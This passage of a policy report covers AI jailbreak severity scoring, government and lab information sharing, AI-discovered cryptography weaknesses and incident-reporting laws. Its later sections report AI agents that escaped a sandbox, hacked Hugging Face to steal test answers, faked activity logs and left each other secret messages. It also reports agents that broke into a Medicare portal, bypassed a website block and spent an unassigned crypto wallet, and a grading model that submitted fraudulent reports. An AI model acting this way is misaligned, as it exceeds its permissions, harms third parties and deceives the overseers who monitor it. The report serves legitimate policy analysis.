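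| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors first score capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if it seems too low for the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. The ban on lowering it is meant to stop developers from explaining away an embarrassing score.

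Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, they would have gained a way into a vast number of computers, so the capability gain would be high. If the technique could find only that one flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would reduce the total. But assessors could still raise the level, because the draft allows this for a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

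If someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is level 0. The model's output is the same in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

With the scale, the two sides in June could have tested a specific question. If Anthropic's comparison was right, Amazon's jailbreak was level 0. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, as officials claimed, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. CAISI could have found out which side was right, probably within days, by giving the same tasks to several other models.

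The draft also has weaknesses. The most important score depends on which other tools the assessors count as available, a choice they make before the floor applies. A developer that wanted a low score could compare its model with a rival's most capable product. The baseline also rises over time. If one company releases a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of everyone else's models score as less severe, although the world has become more dangerous. The scale can therefore help officials decide whether withdrawing one model would achieve anything, but a low score doesn't mean the ability is harmless.

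Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. There is no clear sign that a government or another developer has formally adopted it, or that Anthropic has published a revised version.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

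OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI gave the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

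OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It also reported that the strongest version, Sol, had not crossed OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself.

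The government therefore treated the two companies differently. It publicly objected to a flaw in the safeguards of an Anthropic model that was already on sale, but it acted on OpenAI's model because of the model's ability, before anyone had reported a flaw. Researchers have since found a universal jailbreak in Sol as well, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, but no export order against OpenAI is publicly known.

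### How voluntary is a request after an order?

A White House official objected when reporters wrote that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the full launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Other officials had given a different impression. On 13 June, one told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. When officials make such statements, their requests are voluntary only in the sense that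 no statute requires the company to agree.

OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. According to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also wrote that it phased the release partly because it was uncertain what Sol could do. A 13-day delay is a small sacrifice for government testing and a calmer launch. We can't tell how much fear of an export order also influenced OpenAI, and the company may not know either. It cooperated again when officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra later that summer.

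A government request can be worse than an order for everyone outside the company, because it may leave them with no legal document to challenge. Legion LegalTech could sue over Lutnick's letter, but a hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not on the list had no such document. The government had also published no criteria that the hospital could claim to meet.

The order may also make voluntary cooperation less attractive. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and still had to withdraw it three days after the launch. An unnamed cyber lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why the next developer would want to collaborate if officials could act so aggressively on results that the company believes are wrong. But a developer that avoids working with officials has no allies in government when a rival or an investor reports a jailbreak. The second worry seems to have been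 stronger so far, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were working more closely with officials by the end of June. No developer is known to have refused a request since then, so neither the Commerce Department's willingness to repeat the order nor its legal power to do so has been tested.

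## What do labs and governments tell each other voluntarily?

To settle the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Laws now require some AI incidents to be reported, but most of what companies and officials tell each other about attacks, flaws and dangerous discoveries is still voluntary.

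### Reports on misuse

In a threat intelligence report, a company describes people it has caught using its models to do harm. OpenAI and Microsoft published an early one in February 2024, announcing that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for routine tasks such as translation, research and fixing code.

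By late 2025 the cases were more serious. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is backed by the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. It told the public in mid-November.

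Victims and officials therefore heard about the attack within days or weeks, while everyone else heard after two months. Some delay makes sense while investigators are still following the attackers. Security researchers complained that the published report lacked technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, which other organisations needed to check their own networks.

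Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they get good publicity from reporting misuse they stopped. The reports show that a given kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or how much of it the companies miss.

### Sharing among rivals

A hacker who loses an account with one developer can open another with a competitor. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others with small changes, so a warning from a rival can save a company a lot of time.

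The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, exists partly to pass warnings between its members. In March 2025 it announced that all of them, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to attack or misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time. Members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or how quickly they receive warnings.

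### The government's own channels

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, after two exercises with companies and foreign agencies. The playbook sets out what companies should include in voluntary reports of attacks on AI systems or flaws in them, and how CISA will analyse the reports and pass them on.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out plans for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks have had a similar centre since 1999. When one bank sees a new attack, it alerts the others through the centre, usually without having to identify itself. The AI centre would pass warnings about AI threats to operators of critical infrastructure, many of which have no direct contact with an AI developer.

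Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026 to form the vulnerability clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. One of its tasks is to "deconflict" the search for software flaws. For example, if three AI companies and a bank all scan the same free program, the two volunteers who maintain it could receive four overlapping sets of reports. The clearinghouse could arrange for one company to do the scan, confirm which flaws are real, and help distribute the patches to everyone who runs the program.

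Section 2(d) does not limit how long the clearinghouse may keep a flaw secret or stop the NSA from using it for spying before a patch is ready. Anthropic has promised to take part, but neither that promise nor the deadline proves that the clearinghouse has started to fix anything.

| Channel | What passes through it | Between whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence reports | Cases of state-backed and criminal misuse | Companies to victims and authorities, later the public | In regular use |
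| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Signed by March 2025; exchanges are private |
| CISA playbook | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Companies and CISA | Published January 2025; voluntary guidance |
| AI sharing centre | Warnings about AI threats | Homeland Security and infrastructure operators | Planned |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Software flaws and patches | AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies | Due by 2 July 2026; no public results known |

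### The nuclear-weapons classifier

Governments also share information with companies, although secrecy laws make this harder. The best documented example is a safety classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

A student asking how a centrifuge enriches uranium may use many of the same words as someone trying to build a bomb. The NNSA knew how to tell the two apart, but much of that knowledge is classified, and Anthropic did not want to give the agency its users' conversations to check.

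The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers used the list to build a classifier, and the two sides tested it on several hundred invented conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent.

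These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was small. A few hundred examples can't rule out a false alarm rate of half a percent, which would affect many people on a service of Claude's size. Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations, while news from the Middle East was leading more people to ask about nuclear weapons. The classifier also missed about one dangerous conversation in 19, so a persistent user might get past it by rephrasing the question.

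The method may matter more than the score. The government turned secret knowledge into a list that people without clearances could use, and Anthropic protected its users' privacy by testing on invented text. Anthropic also offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Officials could do something similar for chemical or biological weapons, though biology would be harder because so much legitimate research resembles dangerous research.

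### Why companies hold back

A useful warning can give away a trade secret. If a company tells its rivals that a new training method has made its model much better at designing viruses, the rivals also learn about the method.

Competition law adds to this caution. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, which covers a warning about a hacker fairly well. But if several developers compared their models' dangerous abilities and then agreed to delay their releases, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to limit supply.

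A report also creates a dated record that the company knew about a flaw. If criminals later exploit the flaw, the victims' lawyers will ask why the company kept selling the product.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to ease these fears. It shields companies from lawsuits and competition law when they share certain technical details of cyber threats, and it requires them to remove irrelevant personal information first. However, Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it for short periods. The extension passed in early 2026 lasts only until 30 September of that year, so a lawyer advising a company first has to check whether the law is in force.

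Even when it is in force, the law is poorly suited to AI. It protects information about attacks on computer systems, and a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain nerve gas probably doesn't count as such an attack. Its protection from lawsuits also depends largely on companies reporting through the Department of Homeland Security. A company that reports to the NSA, CAISI or the Treasury's clearinghouse instead may not have that protection, and an executive order can't extend it to those reports.

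Privacy and secrecy rules limit what each side can share. American law generally bars communications providers from voluntarily giving the government their customers' messages, except in cases such as emergencies. It is unclear how far the law covers chatbots. Officials can't show classified evidence to engineers who lack a security clearance, and foreign engineers usually can't get one.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

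Internet encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, a computer multiplies two enormous prime numbers, and an eavesdropper would have to work out the two primes from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of today's web traffic, uses a different calculation with the same property. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing one of these calculations, every system that relies on it becomes weaker, however careful its programmers were.

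Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses of this mathematical kind while testing unreleased models in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

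On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new NIST standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand the quantum computers that people may one day build. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. Anthropic concluded that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, though it lowered the company's long-term confidence in the method.

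On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said in its press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies backed the call the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

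Many readers assumed that the NSA meant Anthropic's paper. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an article in a specialist publication, linked the two. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected this assumption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but concerned other algorithms. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

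The *Financial Times* identified Anthropic and OpenAI that Thursday, and the companies confirmed its report two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new NIST standards.

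The companies did not name the affected algorithms or the models. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

### Urgent, but no immediate threat

The official warnings of 2 December seemed to contradict each other. The NSA told network owners to move immediately, but it also joined CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director in stating that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

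The joint statement and the press release can both be true. In the joint statement, the NSA and its partners were reassuring the public, while the press release was mainly for people who run classified and military systems. Foreign spies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A military plan that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk today, even if the first practical attack is ten years away. Replacing encryption across a large organisation also takes years, so it has to start well before an attack becomes practical.

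But officials did not explain this clearly, and their wording left room for worry. A threat could be immediate for a few targets, or become widespread in two years, without being "immediate and widespread". Whitehouse said more plainly that there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

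NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, added to the confusion on the evening of 3 December. It said that, after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic", apparently meaning the published paper, it was confident in its post-quantum standards. It did not name the older algorithms at issue in the private reports.

Other people commented instead. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that he suggested in a post he later deleted that it was worse than a break of RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

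*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported on 5 December that cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. Investors had reason to worry about cryptocurrencies in particular, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns each coin. A thief who could reverse the calculation could spend other people's coins.

According to Sabin, cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. The warnings probably do not explain the whole slump, because bitcoin had been falling since early September. But people clearly traded on guesses about a discovery that only a few insiders understood.

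The statements of 5 December were meant to restore calm. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. He also reminded the companies of their promises in the White House accord, a voluntary pledge six of them had signed in September. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody needed to hoard food.

### A flaw without a patch

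Security researchers handle ordinary software flaws through an established process called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company that makes the browser and keeps quiet while its engineers write a patch. The researcher publishes the details after the patch is out or after an agreed period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

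That procedure does not work for a weakness in the mathematics. No single vendor owns elliptic curves, and thousands of companies have built them into phones, bank cards, cars and medical equipment. Two machines can switch to a new method only if both support it, and some older equipment cannot be updated. A patch also would not protect messages that a foreign spy agency has already recorded.

Some will have more work to do than others. Whitehouse told Martin and other journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A hospital with a 15-year-old scanner may have to replace it or disconnect it from the network.

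If the companies had set a 90-day deadline in the summer, it would have passed before most organisations had begun to move. Without a deadline, nobody outside the government and a few companies can press for faster action. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still gives the highest-priority British systems until the end of 2030, which hints at how seriously the two companies take the problem. They may be moving faster partly because they are rich, technically skilled and obvious targets for spies.

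### The case for withholding

Publishing the method now would give attackers a tool years before many defenders could protect themselves. Even the name of the algorithm would help them, because a mathematician who knows that a shortcut exists will search much harder for it. VandeHei reported that American intelligence officials also feared China could steal the work and use it to crack encryption.

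This is a strong argument for keeping the method secret, at least for a time, but a weaker one for keeping the algorithm's name secret, because the government has already revealed much of that information. In guidance published with its warning, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, though it did not say that anyone had weakened them.

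Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, studied the list and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used curve of this kind, was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that are still far from practical.

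If they have read the clues correctly, foreign intelligence services can too, and the secrecy now mainly hurts defenders who lack the skill to do so. But if they have misread them, companies may rush to replace the wrong thing first.

Two companies also found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. The companies acknowledge this in their joint statement, writing that American labs "are not the only research labs". Secrecy can delay further discovery, but nobody knows for how long.

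### Who gets to know

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects that everyone depends on this encryption, yet only a few people may know what is wrong with it. As he understands it, those who know have sworn to keep quiet. Academic cryptographers who speak out risk losing access to the biggest development of their careers. NIST, whose job is to advise civilians, has said very little. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

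They distrust the NSA because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The labs say the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. The US government uses an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian considers it unbalanced. There is no public evidence that the NSA found these weaknesses first. The NSA has also called for everyone to move to stronger encryption, which is weak evidence against the idea that it wants to keep exploiting older encryption.

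Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. Anthropic's paper of 30 November shows how this can work. Outside experts saw the results and, within days, publicly judged the attack interesting but no threat to encryption in use. That case was easier because the attack was impractical. For the secret findings, experts could still confirm which systems are at risk and how urgent the work is without revealing the method.

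The government may instead be moving towards tighter control. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering security clearances for specialists who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a rule that they submit significant findings to the agency first. A source cited by Reuters said that Anthropic's work in this area had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had largely stopped its own in November. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause.

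On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies have not publicly described such a request, but on 5 December they made a point of defending this kind of research. They quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

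If the reports of a pause are accurate, the pause could affect what companies share next time. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their discovery. A developer that expects to lose a line of research whenever it reports a result has a reason to wait to report until it is more certain, or to avoid looking for such results. Officials would then learn about the next weakness later, perhaps from an attack.

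## Which incidents must labs report?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell the government about the weaknesses they found in encryption. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that now require developers to tell officials when a frontier model causes serious harm. When AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, none of these laws clearly required the developers to report it.

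### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Four kinds of event count:

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
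- **Catastrophe.** A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
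- **Deception.** A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the last of these can apply before any actual harm has occurred.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

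New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Davis Polk, another law firm, says reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI compliance company, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

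The shorter deadline does not add to the kinds of incident labs must report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has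 refused.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Frontier developers, as in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations |
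| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception of the developer | The same | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
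| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Source | California Legislature | Davis Polk; Braidwood | Legal texts |

California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

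Federal action could still displace the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden any of the three laws by early December 2026. In California, Cal OES can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of SB 53's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

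### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to the Australian parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website where Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, publishes statistics. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

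OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, when it was reviewing billions of past training and test runs after a more serious attack by its agents in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company wrote to Services Australia only on 10 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that collects press reports.

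That was a poor reason to wait. The flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in September. A two-line warning in August could have let the agency fix it a month earlier, and the detailed account could have come later.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny notes that Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September.

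Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

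### Would any law have required a report?

Probably not. The table counts each deadline from 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach.

| Law | Did the breach qualify? | Who would have received a report | Deadline if it had qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI | Cal OES | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No. The law is not yet in force and has the same definition | New York's Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
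| EU AI Act | Unclear, but probably not | EU AI Office | 17 August, under the Code |

The European rules are unclear because the Code and the Act don't quite match. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, so a break-in that causes none of the harms listed in the Act may not count. The Act also mainly governs models that a company has put on the European market, and this incident involved an internal agent on an Australian website.

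If the breach had qualified, any of these deadlines would have required a report at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its governor, legislature and state agencies, and to the US federal government, but the list does not include foreign governments. Australia would have depended on the US government to pass the news on.

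### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that led OpenAI to search its records was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could hack with their hacking classifiers switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

The models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting the sandbox to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, then stole login details and broke into its servers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later,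 OpenAI said its models were responsible.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law's exclusion for tests covers only deception, and only when the test was meant to provoke it, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company.

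They still doubted that the attack qualified. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and it was hard to argue that an incident with no injuries and limited costs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Later evidence strengthens the case on the first point. In late August the non-profit evaluator METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. Snow gave his view before METR's report, and Cal OES is not known to have changed it.

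### The other cases

The Hugging Face attack led companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta has since disclosed incidents as well.

OpenAI did not disclose every case itself. On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, which dated from May, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

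OpenAI published the first six reports under that framework in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions. One agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to finish a task, having decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

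| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki takeover | May | Not public | 4 September, from researchers |
| Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Late September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | After Hugging Face had stopped the attack | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
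| Claude break-ins | Not stated | In a review after 21 July | 30 July |
| False reports by a grading model | 6 October | By mid-October | By mid-October |

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI generally took months to find or disclose them. The last row is more encouraging because OpenAI published that case within ten days. It involved a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models, which tried to upload fraudulent reports about a test. OpenAI says it now monitors all its training and test runs for misbehaviour and has cut off models' access to the live internet during those runs. The quick disclosure is what we would expect if the monitoring works, though one case doesn't prove that it does.

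The grading model's behaviour is also closer to California's definition than most of the break-ins are, because it involved false reports about OpenAI's own test. OpenAI might still argue that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### What the laws miss

The harm thresholds exclude almost all near misses. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require a report unless someone died or was injured. The financial loss would make no difference, because the $1 billion test covers only damage from what a model does, and a fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would hear about a mass-casualty event anyway. Officials need reports that warn them before one happens.

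None of the three laws in the first table requires the developer to tell the victim. Services Australia, for example, needed to know about the flaw in its website. A foreign victim is especially likely not to be told, because its government receives no reports either.

The gap in reporting is more complicated for incidents that happen before a model's release. SB 53 covers these incidents, and it also requires the largest developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But each company writes its own assessments, so an agent's break-in might never appear in a summary. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the clause that lets the state pass on incident reports does not mention them.

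Companies also decide whether an event qualifies. A developer that reads the definition narrowly won't report events that fall outside its reading, and the Attorney General can sue over a missing report only after learning of the incident some other way. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records breaks no deadline for the incidents it overlooks. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their cases only because they went back and looked.

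Outsiders can't yet check how well incident reporting is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. There appear to be no official figures for reports received in California or the EU. Cal OES must produce anonymized annual summaries from 1 January 2027. If a summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or companies decided that none qualified.

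### Would lower thresholds flood the agencies?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The concern is reasonable, because the agency has to review every report a developer submits and also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Models often cheat on tests, so a rule that covered any disobedience could produce thousands of reports and make the few that matter hard to find.

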